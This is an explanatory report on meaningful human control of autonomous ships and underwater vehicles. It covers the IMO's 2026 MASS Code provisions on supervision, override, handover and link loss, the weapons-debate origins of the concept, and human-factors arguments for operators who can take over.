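# Meaningful human control of autonomous ships and underwater vehicles: regulation and safety cases

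## Autonomous ships, underwater vehicles and the idea of meaningful human control

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) as ships that can operate, to a varying degree, independently of human interaction. This covers both ships whose crews sometimes let software steer and ships with nobody aboard. Unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) range from machines that a pilot steers through a cable to untethered craft that carry out a whole survey on their own.

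Meaningful human control (MHC) is the principle that people should stay involved enough with autonomous ships and underwater vehicles to direct them and to fairly be held responsible for what they do. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that the term has wide support but no agreed meaning. Most of the disagreement is about how much involvement is enough for a given machine.

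### The machines

Many ships with autonomous functions still carry a crew. The Olympia Dream Seto, a 65-metre passenger ferry, has sailed between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima in Japan since December 2025 with software that can navigate the ship. In a demonstration that Science Japan reported, the ferry detected a ship ahead and changed its route without help. Its operator planned to make full use of the software only once the crew knew it better.

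The Reach Remote 1, by contrast, is a 24-metre Norwegian vessel for underwater inspection work with no crew on board. People run it from a remote operations centre (ROC) on shore. It started work in April 2025 accompanied by a support vessel, and that October its operator, Reach Subsea (2025), announced a permit to sail without one. By May 2026 it was inspecting gas infrastructure between Britain and Norway. The British regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, described the vessel as "fully autonomous" in *UK Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), whereas the company's own notice was about remote operation. The company's term fits better because people ashore control the vessel, and the difference shows that even regulators can use these words loosely.

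The Genbu, a 135-metre Japanese container ship that navigates itself, entered regular service between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026. According to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), its navigation is equivalent to Level 4 on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At that level, the system can operate without human intervention only in a designated area and under certain conditions. The Genbu still has a crew. The foundation, which runs the project, wants the software to lighten their work at a time when Japan's coastal seafarers are ageing and hard to replace.

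Underwater vehicles divide mainly into those with a cable and those without. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is a UUV with a cable that carries the pilot's commands down and pictures back up. The ship Reach Remote 1 carries an ROV. *Reach Remote 1 Named 'Ship of the Year 2024' at SMM*, from Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that supplied much of the technology, described plans for a robotic arm that could adjust valves or move debris, with Reach Subsea's staff piloting the ROV from an operations centre.

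An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is untethered and carries out its mission without continuous human direction. AUVs already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines and cables for the offshore industry. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* adds that they and small uncrewed surface craft are advancing faster than large autonomous ships, partly because they usually stay in national waters under national rules. The survey company Ocean Infinity operates AUVs alongside remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) and shore centres. CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* reported that the company agreed with Singapore's port authority in August 2026 to trial such operations in port waters.

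### From degrees of autonomy to modes of operation

When the IMO first examined how its treaties would apply to such ships, it sorted them into four degrees of autonomy. Mandrioli, in *Autonomous Navigation and International Law*, quotes them in full; in short they are:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship. Some processes are automated and may at times run unsupervised, but the seafarers are ready to take control.
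2. People at another location control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
3. People at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The Reach Remote 1 fits degree three reasonably well, but the Genbu is harder to classify. Its software navigates parts of the voyage as in degree four, but seafarers stand ready to take control, which puts the ship in degree one, along with a ferry whose crew were still getting used to their system. A single degree for the whole ship hides how control is divided between the software and the crew.

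The IMO left the four degrees of autonomy out of its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026. An applicant for approval under the Code describes the ship's modes of operation function by function, stating which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs each, who supervises, and from where. The mode may change between phases of a voyage. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, welcomes the change because one function may run autonomously while another needs someone ashore and a third needs people on board, and the mix may shift with traffic, weather or connection quality. The question of who controls the ship may therefore also have several answers at once.

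The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version is due to be adopted by July 2030 and to enter into force in January 2032.

### Where the phrase comes from

Meaningful human control began as a demand about weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and its early paper *Killer Robots* (2013) shows why it specified "meaningful" control. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as a small technical step, and judged that this could be lawful. The two positions were compatible because a person always sets the parameters of a mission, however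 autonomous the weapon, but Article 36 argued that setting parameters was not enough.

The group asked instead for control over each individual attack, with at least three elements. First, the operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In the group's view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each needed timely thought about target and context.

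The same paper discusses ship-mounted anti-missile systems, which were already firing automatically. Their defenders argued that they were lawful because the operator understood the sensors and controlled where and for how long the system ran. The operator controlled the conditions of use but did not approve each shot. Article 36 did not reject this kind of control outright, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how strict the conditions had to be.

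As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, it lost the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned that people could now mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The ambiguity is worse at sea, because an attack is a single event with a target, whereas navigation is a long run of mostly small decisions. A person might control the voyage, one function of the ship or every change of course.

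Albrecht and colleagues recount how the idea of meaningful human control spread from weapons to self-driving cars and automated decision systems. Mandrioli then applied it to ships by analogy, reasoning that if an attack may be lawful only under meaningful human control, perhaps the law of the sea contains a similar condition for navigation. He limited the question to remotely controlled ships without seafarers on board and fully autonomous ships, the IMO's third and fourth degrees of autonomy.

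### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the debate uses three terms for a person's position relative to the machine. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Albrecht and colleagues take their definitions from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence.

A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. For example, an ROV pilot who uses the vehicle's arm to turn a valve is in the loop, because the arm moves when the pilot moves it.

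A human on the loop contributes to the system's design, then monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. In February 2026 Massterly, a Norwegian company that runs ships from shore, began a trial in which one operator supervised three vessels. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the first shift. One of the vessels was the Yara Birkeland, a container ship that, according to the fertiliser company Yara, made its first autonomous voyage under human supervision in March 2023. Bridge teams stayed aboard during the trial, and the operator said that talking with them made the arrangement work, so the trial shows little about supervising uncrewed ships. Ocean Infinity supervises uncrewed vessels that carry out coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the company, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't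 Mean Operating Without People* that its operators monitor several vessels at once and intervene when required.

A human in command decides when and how to use the system but has no part in its individual decisions afterwards. For example, a team surveying the seabed with an AUV may choose the area, the task and the launch time, then be unable to reach the vehicle until it surfaces. This is common because radio waves fade quickly in water, although some AUVs can exchange slow acoustic messages with people at the surface.

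Albrecht and colleagues consider a human in the loop the best fit with meaningful human control (MHC), accept a human on the loop where less is ethically at stake, and hold that being in command does not amount to MHC. Their ranking assumes that the purpose of control is to make someone responsible for individual decisions, so someone who wants control for another reason need not accept it. A person in the loop may also exercise little real control. In their example, a person who presses a button every time a light comes on authorises every decision without assessing any of them.

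### What control is for

Writers on MHC often don't say what purpose it should serve, which Albrecht and colleagues consider one of the debate's weaknesses. MHC has at least three possible purposes, and their requirements differ.

Human control may prevent accidents. A person can notice that the software has mistaken a fishing boat for a buoy, or can take the ship out of a situation that its designers never foresaw. On this view the human is one safeguard among several, and the case for keeping one depends on whether it prevents accidents. That case would weaken if software became better than people at avoiding collisions, which Albrecht and colleagues think is likely at some point. A badly timed human intervention might then add to the danger.

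Control may also keep someone responsible. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that seems to deserve blame although no person had enough control to be blamed for it. The standard example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian while driving itself, where neither the operator nor the designer seemed to have had enough control. Better software makes such events rarer but does not settle who is responsible for those that still happen. Having a person with real knowledge and authority would help, but naming someone who had no chance to act only puts the blame on a person who does not deserve it.

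Many opponents of autonomous weapons hold that letting a machine decide whether a person lives or dies violates human dignity, even if the machine would choose correctly and a commander would accept the blame. This argument is strong for an armed vessel but barely applies to a pipeline survey.

The purposes of human control can apply to very different degrees, even for a single vehicle. An AUV mapping an empty stretch of deep seabed endangers few people, so it needs little supervision to prevent accidents. If it damages a telecommunications cable, however, the cable's owner will want to know who is accountable. Adding a warhead would raise the question of dignity, even if the navigation software stayed the same.

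### Safety cases and the main treaties

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its main claim might be, for example, that a vessel can inspect pipelines in the North Sea without an escort. Narrower claims about avoiding collisions or coping with a lost radio link support the main claim, and each rests on tests, analysis or operating records. The company that wants to use the system usually prepares the case, mainly for the regulator. For a ship, the regulator is the maritime authority of the flag State, the State whose nationality the ship has. Under the MASS Code, that authority judges a description of the intended operation, a risk assessment and test results against the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. According to Kongsberg, the Norwegian authority demanded extensive reporting and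 risk assessments before it let the Reach Remote 1 sail alone. Classification societies, private bodies that inspect and certify ships, examine similar evidence, and insurers and banks rely on their findings. The Genbu needed both kinds of approval. The classification society ClassNK certified it four days before it entered service, and the Japanese transport ministry approved it two days later.

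Four treaties form the legal background:

- The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out the rights and duties of States at sea, including the flag State's duty to ensure that a master and officers are in charge of each ship.
- The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) lays down minimum safety standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships.
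- The 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) are the traffic rules of the sea, covering matters such as keeping a lookout and giving way.
- The 1978 convention on standards of training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW) governs the qualifications of seafarers and how they keep watch.

The IMO developed its treaties on the basis that every ship would carry at least a minimum crew, and it wrote the MASS Code to supplement them.

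### Three views of control at sea

One view of meaningful human control is that a qualified person must be able to take over the vessel at any time. Another is that people can exercise control in advance by designing and certifying limits on what the machine may do, provided that its behaviour follows human reasons and an identifiable person understands that behaviour well enough to answer for it. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control is not viable in some maritime applications, and a third view, based on that conclusion, is that regulators should rely on demonstrated safety there instead.

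## What the IMO's 2026 code requires of human control

The MASS Code, contained in resolution MSC.595(111), lists "human oversight and control" among its objectives and never uses the phrase "meaningful human control" (IMO, 2026). The word "human" matters because the Code defines control as purposeful action on a process and allows either a person or software to carry it out.

Article 36 wanted human control of weapons to include information, a positive action by a person, and accountability. The Code covers information and accountability in some detail, but it mostly requires that a person be able to step in at any time rather than take a positive action. Software may therefore act first and a person may correct it afterwards.

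The Code is voluntary, so every provision uses the word "should". Once a flag State decides to apply the Code, however, a ship gets its safety certificate only after a survey confirms that it complies. Part II applies to every ship that seeks approval, and it contains the duties of masters and operators and the principles for software and alerts. Part III contains the clauses on navigation, override, connectivity and handover. The flag State may agree to waive chapters of Part III, depending on the ship's functions. The waiver seems to be for functions a ship does not have, such as remote operations on a ship with no shore centre.

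### What operators must be able to do

Section 8.7, the centre of the IMO's position, applies to everyone responsible for managing the ship's operations, on board or ashore. They should be able to understand the information the system provides, supervise the system, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override "if required". This describes a human on the loop. Someone who only chose the voyage and launched the ship would not meet this standard.

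The same section goes further, stating that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody can meet that literally, because taking over in a busy port approach carries some risk even for an experienced officer on the bridge. It makes more sense as a demand that companies plan for and practise takeovers.

Operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Situational awareness in the Code means perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The operator would therefore need more than a live picture from the bow, for example knowing which manoeuvre the software is about to make and where a crossing ferry will be in five minutes.

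Section 10.7 sets matching principles for the people who design the software. The software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and let them check at any time whether its output is right and how well it is performing. Operators should be able to take over or adjust its behaviour "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption", and get confirmation of their commands where necessary. So if an operator misses a developing collision because the display was late or ambiguous, the software has failed to meet the Code, whatever the operator did. A neighbouring clause requires software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes". This is hard to meet for image recognition based on machine learning, and the only test is whether relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology.

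Chapter 13 covers alerts, which operators depend on heavily when they supervise rather than steer. If practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and the system should keep high-priority alerts to a minimum. Each alert should tell the operator enough to understand the consequences and decide what to do. These provisions respond to the known problem of alarm overload. According to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian classification society DNV, the IMO is also preparing standards for engine control rooms because alarms can overwhelm the people there at critical moments.

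The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. Alerts should sound, for instance, when a critical system is about to exceed its limits, when the ship enters a fallback state, and when it needs to enter one but cannot. Once an emergency alarm goes off, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

### One master at a time

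Under section 8.7 of the Code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene when necessary.

This rule came from a joint working group of the IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees. At its first session, the group only drew up a table of preferred options on matters such as the master's role (IMO, *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*). It agreed on the rule at its second session, in April 2023. The agreed wording (IMO, *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, 2023) is close to the Code's. The main difference is that the 2023 version applied the rule regardless of "degree or level of autonomy" as well as mode of operation.

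The working group also agreed that the master might not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else was on board. Section 14.2.1 of the Code is firmer. It allows the master to be on board or at an operations centre, but says the master should be on board "if there are crew or persons on board". The Genbu would therefore need a master aboard because it has a crew, while a cargo ship with nobody on board could have its master ashore. Read literally, the rule would also apply when a technician boards an empty ship for repairs, or when the ship picks up survivors. The IMO is very unlikely to have intended the second case, since another chapter provides for survivors to communicate with the operations centre.

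Several masters may be responsible for a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. This would let masters ashore work in shifts. Before taking over, each master should have enough time to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

The Code is less clear about what a master may delegate. The master's role stayed on the joint group's agenda after 2023, according to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The Maritime Safety Committee, which adopted the Code, considered the question in May 2026 but saw no need for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage", according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). On a conventional ship, officers run most watches and call the master when they need to. The Code allows remote operators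 to keep watch, and the master may be in the next room or in another country. It requires clear lines of authority but leaves each company to decide when an operator must call the master.

### Approving the voyage, overriding the software and handing over

The Code's clauses on voyage planning come closest to requiring a human to act. If someone gives the navigation system a voyage plan, the system should be unable to use or modify it until the master has verified and approved it. If the software drafts the plan itself, it should present the draft in a form that allows the master to approve it.

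After that, the software should follow the route within preset limits and alert the master when circumstances call for a departure from the plan. The clause on avoiding collisions and groundings contains no approval step. Under it, manoeuvres should be timely, follow the collision regulations, rest on a risk assessment and not create another intolerable danger. The IMO thus requires a human decision on the voyage as a whole, while the software can decide individual turns provided that someone is able to overrule it.

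Under section 16.5, operators should be able to override the navigation system from any location where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the navigation system. Otherwise, a fault that sends the ship the wrong way might also disable the override. On an uncrewed ship, the command still has to travel over a communication link, so an override that is independent of the navigation software may depend on the same satellite as that software.

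Control may also pass between the ship and a centre, or between two centres. Under section 18.2.5, people should not be able to control the ship from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which has control. Control should not be lost during the transfer, and the transfer should remain possible during a failure or emergency at the centre. An emergency transfer may not leave a new master or watchkeeper enough time to understand the ship's situation. If a fire forces one centre to pass a ship to another, the second centre may have the controls within seconds, before the person there knows much about the traffic around the ship.

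### What happens when a ship loses its satellite link

Chapter 17 covers connectivity, which the Code treats as essential for remote monitoring or control. Each ship should have its own connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage and mode of operation, and measures ready for when the connection fails to meet them. The chapter itself sets no minimum bandwidth or maximum delay.

Suppose operators ashore are remotely navigating a cargo ship along a coast with nobody on board, and the ship also has software that can navigate by itself. The ship's **operational envelope** describes what the whole ship can safely do, including where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, with what connection to shore, and how people and software divide the tasks. The IMO's example of a traffic limit is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, with the applicant filling in the number. Each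 system on the ship also has an **operational design domain**, the range of conditions in which that system works as intended. For remote navigation, this might include enough bandwidth for live video.

The main satellite link fails first. A second link takes over the full load, because a single failure should not reduce the ship's communication capacity. The operators receive an alert that the ship no longer has a backup, but they can navigate as before.

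Heavy rain then weakens the second link. The ship sends its most important data first, in an order its owner set in advance, so the radar picture reaches the centre but the video does not. Remote navigation is now outside its design domain, and the system should detect this. The software on board starts steering while the operators supervise with the data they still have. The ship as a whole is still within its envelope, so it is in a **degraded state** and may continue. The envelope should allow for all reasonably foreseeable degraded states.

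Then the second link fails completely. If the envelope requires contact with shore in these waters, the ship can no longer stay within it and should enter a **fallback state**. It might slow down and hold position, or drop anchor, which the Code expects a ship to be able to do autonomously or on remote command. The designers should have defined the response beforehand, assessed its risks and made it testable. Depending on those risks, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state. For example, anchoring does not work in deep water, and stopping in a shipping lane could be worse than carrying on.

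Finally, suppose the engine fails and a current carries the ship towards the shore. If no fallback state can deal with this, the company activates a **contingency plan**, perhaps by warning the coastal authorities and sending a tug. Under the Code, a ship is "unsafe" if faults have taken it outside its envelope and it has not reached a fallback state. If the link returns before the ship becomes unsafe, the ship should follow a predefined recovery procedure, and the operators need time to work out what has happened before they resume control.

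The Code does not always use these terms consistently. A clause on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance after a failure, which would count as a degraded state elsewhere. The difference affects human control because the voyage may continue normally in a degraded state, whereas a fallback state is an extra layer of protection for a ship that has left its envelope.

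While the link is down, the master remains responsible for the ship but cannot intervene. Humans then control the ship only through earlier decisions about when it should enter a fallback state and what it should do there. The ship should also notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it cannot do so if no communication channel is working, and they would have to infer its behaviour from the plan.

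The Code requires a company to have a separate mechanism that isolates an operations centre and shuts down its communications and control if someone breaches its security. The ship should then enter a fallback state unless another secure location can take over. Otherwise, an intruder at a control station would have the same power to override the ship as its rightful operator.

### Whether oversight contradicts autonomy

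The Code defines "autonomous" systems as able to determine control actions without human intervention, but it also provides that people should always be ready to intervene. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees an apparent contradiction here and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She used an advanced draft, but the adopted Code keeps both provisions.

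The definition is compatible with human oversight. It covers processes and equipment rather than whole ships, and applies only "under specified conditions". Software that chooses and carries out a turn by itself fits the definition even if an officer is watching and could stop it. Friedman also read the minimum manning rules as requiring people on board, which would strengthen her point. In the adopted text, however, remote operators can fill the required positions, and the manning document lists which positions are on board and which are ashore.

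She also asks whether remote operation could be automatic, with computers on ship and shore communicating without people. The adopted Code defines remote operation as operation from outside the ship and does not specify who or what performs it. But it defines a remote operator as a qualified person, and the duties of oversight and command still apply. Software ashore could therefore do much of the work, but it could not replace the people responsible for it.

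The word "always" is harder to interpret. The Code's outline for describing a ship's operations lists "areas requiring connectivity" among the possible geographical limits, which suggests that a ship might operate without a connection elsewhere. If nobody were on board, no one could take over while the ship was disconnected. Either the duty in section 8.7 rules out such voyages, or it has an exception that the Code does not state. A company planning an uncrewed ocean crossing with gaps in satellite coverage would need its flag State to decide which reading applies.

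A person who must be ready to take over at any moment has to stay alert while doing very little, and paying that person reduces what the owner saves by automating. The IMO says that watchkeeping duties should "maintain operational attentiveness", but gives no method for achieving this.

### How much time and how many ships

The Code does not specify how long "ample time" is. The override equipment should work immediately, but the person using it first has to understand the situation, and how long they have depends on where the ship is. Two ships approaching each other at a combined 30 knots cover six nautical miles in 12 minutes and one nautical mile in two minutes. On an empty ocean, an operator might have an hour.

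A single figure would therefore be wrong for most ships, which is a fair argument for leaving it out. But without one, the company proposes how much time is ample and the flag State decides whether to accept it, so two States may accept different times for similar ships. The Code requires documents that allow the authority to evaluate the operators' expected workload, and operators should help to validate the systems in realistic scenarios. It does not state what result would be good enough, or whether the time is measured from when the danger arises, when the software detects it or when the alert sounds.

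The Code also leaves open how many ships one centre may run, though it provides for centres that run several. Such a centre needs a certificate and a manning document for each ship, and an overall plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag State that issued one of the manning documents must approve the plan. Adding a second ship to a centre whose operators are approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions. Screens that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should trigger an alarm.

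None of this sets a maximum. The Code limits each ship to one master at a time, but it does not settle whether one master may command several ships. The 2023 working group thought this possible "under certain conditions" and invited the committees to work those out. A later draft submission by the United Kingdom returned to the question, but the adopted Code neither permits nor prohibits the practice and sets no conditions for it.

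Other clauses limit how far one master could command several ships. A master who has to be aboard a crewed ship could hardly command a second one. A master ashore should be able to help take control of any ship in an emergency, which would be very difficult if two ships had emergencies at once. Massterly's three-vessel trial could not test this because the bridge teams stayed aboard.

### The timetable to a mandatory code

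The IMO's timetable for binding rules has already slipped. Daily Cargo News reported an earlier road map under which the IMO would adopt the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and the mandatory code would enter into force on 1 January 2028. The IMO adopted the voluntary code between one and two years late and has postponed the mandatory one by four years.

MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that work on the mandatory text is planned for 2028 and adoption for 2030. The IMO's official road map, published as Annex 17 alongside the Code, confirms 1 January 2032 for entry into force. It also includes an assessment of whether the mandatory code is mature enough, with a "possible revision" of that date.

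Several delegations told the IMO in May 2026 that the timetable looked unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to the IMO committee's report. The working group on the Code accepted that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, while recognising that it might have to revisit that target. DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date for entry into force.

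During an "experience-building phase" between the two codes, the IMO will collect and analyse information about how these ships operate. The committee agreed in May to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. Much of what the Code leaves open about people now depends on this work. The committee postponed a Saudi proposal to include human-automation interaction in the Code, and it plans to develop guidance on training remote operators during the phase, with mandatory standards later. Some delegations wanted human factors to get more attention before adoption. The Cook Islands considered the draft's coverage of them insufficient, and the United Kingdom proposed, in a draft submission, repeating the IMO's check of human factors in an earlier version.

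One view in the committee was that the Code does not yet deal adequately with communication networks, and that these networks need a capacity analysis and oversight similar to that of the maritime distress system.

The evidence may come too late to shape the binding rules. DNV notes that the IMO can adopt the mandatory code before completing the experience-building phase. The IMO report also records the view that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

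The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), so as of early December it had made no further decisions. The draft tasks for its working group include a framework for the phase and a reporting template that specifies which data the IMO will collect. If the template leaves out how long operators took to regain control after an alert, or how many ships they were supervising then, the IMO will need other evidence of what "ample time" means.

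## The case for a human who can take over at any time

The strictest view of meaningful human control at sea is that an identified, competent person must know what is happening to the vessel, have the authority to decide what to do, and a working means of doing it while the vessel is under way. The MASS Code comes close to this standard but leaves most of the details to companies and flag States. People who hold this view have tried to work those details out.

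### Who holds this view

Norwegian specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and organisations, have developed the view in depth. Many of them belong to MIDAS, a research project on the human role in future maritime operations that runs from 2022 to 2028. *MIDAS*, by the innovation company ÅKP, puts the project's budget at 28 million kroner. The partners include the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the research institute SINTEF, DNV and three industry clusters. One of these, the Ocean Autonomy Cluster, lists exporting autonomous technology among the project's ambitions, so the people involved want autonomous ships to succeed.

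The conference paper *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) defines meaningful human control as people's ability to control a system so as to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limitations. The "system" includes the people and the organisation as well as the machine. Johnsen and Park also wrote the chapter on engineering meaningful human control in *Safety by Design* (Bjørneseth et al., eds., 2026), an open-access book that MIDAS funded and that draws on aviation, oil and road traffic as well as shipping.

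Sætren gives a shorter test in *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an Ocean Autonomy Cluster article based on the book chapter. Control requires "real authority, situational awareness, time, and the genuine ability to intervene". An override or a final approval button gives someone only the appearance of control if they lack the information or time to use it.

Organisations of shipmasters and seafarers also want a person who can take over, but they put more weight on who is accountable for the ship. These organisations include the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA); the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), to which many seafarers' unions belong; and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners.

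### Why software alone is not enough

The argument starts from the claim that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen to a ship. Johnsen and Park list four weaknesses of AI from a 2021 report by the US National Academies. Software copes well only with situations that its programming or training data covered. It has trouble recognising objects in poor conditions, and limited training data may give it hidden biases. Finally, it matches patterns without understanding cause and effect, so it cannot predict events.

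That last point is out of date, since the best AI models of 2026 can reason about causes. The first two are more relevant to navigation. A camera system trained on few images of half-sunken containers may miss one in heavy spray. More training data would make such failures rarer, but no test can show that none are left.

Another argument for human takeover is that people handle some surprises better than software does. The usual example is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines to a flock of birds shortly after take-off in 2009. Johnsen and Park say the pilots took two minutes to decide what to do, then glided the plane onto the Hudson River. The Ocean Autonomy Cluster credits cockpit design, simulator training and practised teamwork as well as the pilots' skill.

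The landing shows that well-prepared people can improvise, but it makes the case for remote supervision look stronger than it is. The pilots were in the aircraft, minutes after take-off, and had every reason to be alert, whereas an operator ashore might be hours into a quiet watch and learn of the failure from a screen.

Conventional ships depend on people as the last resort. Lützhöft and Earthy (2024), in *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping*, describe how crews fall back on simpler electrical and mechanical systems when the advanced ones fail, down to handwheels on valves. Nobody can turn a handwheel from shore, so an uncrewed ship loses part of its human backup, however good its operations centre is.

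Seafarers' unions raised the same problem in interviews for *The MASS Human Element* (2023), which the ITF produced with two Korean institutes. Representatives of 14 organisations argued that nobody should rely solely on a computer in an emergency, and that a ship needs competent people on board who understand the fuel or batteries it carries. One gave fire as an example.

The unions told the interviewers that jobs were at stake, but a battery fire on a ship with no one aboard is a real problem regardless. Their forecasts have been less reliable. They thought crewless commercial ships were at least a decade away, and 12 of the 14 organisations had no policy on autonomous ships. The Reach Remote 1 started work two years later, though it is much smaller than a typical cargo ship.

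### Someone has to answer for the ship

A ship's master can be held responsible for an accident in a way that software cannot, and a master who will be held responsible needs the power to prevent it. This reason for keeping a person who can take over does not depend on who navigates better, unlike Johnsen and Park's definition, which is about avoiding accidents.

In 2025 the Council of the European Union circulated *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code*, a draft submission to the IMO. The draft lists IFSMA, the ITF and the Nautical Institute as co-sponsors, along with Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. It includes the rule, now in the Code, of one responsible master at a time.

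It also shows what these organisations mean by a competent person. Remote operators who keep watch would need at least the STCW qualifications of seafarers doing the same job on board, plus training in remote operation. Companies would have to include them in the ship's drills and employ enough of them to deal with emergencies and system failures. Nobody ashore should have a duty they cannot carry out safely from there. For example, if the flag State had decided that someone must do a job on board, a remote operator could not certify from a screen that it was safe.

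The co-sponsors wanted to leave the question of whether one master could be in charge of several ships until after the voluntary code, and to keep the existing safe manning principles in the meantime.

Supporters of this view disagree about where the person should be. The draft allows a master ashore if nobody is on board, whereas many of the unions in the 2023 interviews expected ships to keep a crew for the foreseeable future. Elsayed, in *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute's magazine, argues for adequate crewing as a precaution. Someone concerned mainly with accountability for the ship can accept a master in an office, but the battery fire is a reason to want people on board.

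### What the person needs from designers and employers

A person with the authority to take over may still be unable to do so. Johnsen and Park therefore derive requirements for design, training and organisation, and they rank safety measures by a standard scheme, the hierarchy of controls. Removing a hazard ranks highest, followed by replacing it with something safer, engineering measures such as alarms and displays, procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Under this ranking, training operators to use a confusing screen is a weaker measure than improving the screen.

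Designers should first decide which tasks belong to people and which to software. They then carry out a safety-critical task analysis, which breaks down the tasks where a mistake could cause an accident and identifies what the person must know and decide at each step. The results determine the displays, procedures, staffing and training. The display should let an operator grasp the situation at a glance.

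Johnsen and Park also want companies to assess people's readiness as well as the technology's. Under this approach, a collision-avoidance system that had passed all its technical trials would not be ready for service if its operators had never practised taking over from it.

Alarms get particular attention because people learn to ignore bad ones. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *When technology takes the night watch*, which summarises a chapter by Alsos and Bjørneseth, describes a ship where an alarm sounded every five minutes. To silence it, the first officer had to leave the lookout position and walk to the back of the bridge. He eventually stopped checking what the alarms were about.

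Johnsen and Park recommend EEMUA 191, an industry guideline under which an operator can handle about six high-priority alarms an hour. Under the MASS Code, the system need only keep such alarms to a minimum. A regulator can check alarm rates against a figure, but this one comes from industrial control rooms and may not suit ships.

Companies should assess boredom as well as overload, and avoid scheduling critical work at night or during a change of shift. That advice is harder to follow on a ship than on an oil platform, because a ship may well reach a crowded strait at three in the morning.

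Testing should involve real users and unusual conditions. Alsos and Bjørneseth want measurable targets instead of promises that a system is "intuitive". In their example, after one hour of training, 95% of suitably certified navigators should be able to activate a function within 30 seconds. They point to the Unified Bridge, which Rolls-Royce Marine developed with seafarers from the concept stage, as proof that this kind of design works in practice. It has a dedicated button for muting alarms and a single control for the brightness of all the screens. Users liked it and had little wish to go back, though their satisfaction doesn't show that the design reduces accidents.

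The most useful requirement concerns the time an operator needs to deal with an unexpected situation, which Johnsen and Park estimate is typically two to ten minutes. They get the upper figure by dividing an hour by the guideline's six alarms, and the lower one from the Hudson landing, which they regard as an exceptional minimum. They add that automatic radar plotting aids take one to three minutes to identify a problem and that nobody should expect a person to be faster.

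These figures are only a rough guide to what the Code's "ample time" means, because the guideline limits workload rather than measuring how long people take to understand something, and the radar figure describes a machine. Two ships closing at a combined 30 knots cover five nautical miles in ten minutes. An operator who needs ten minutes must therefore get the alert while the other ship is more than five nautical miles away, to leave time for the ship to turn.

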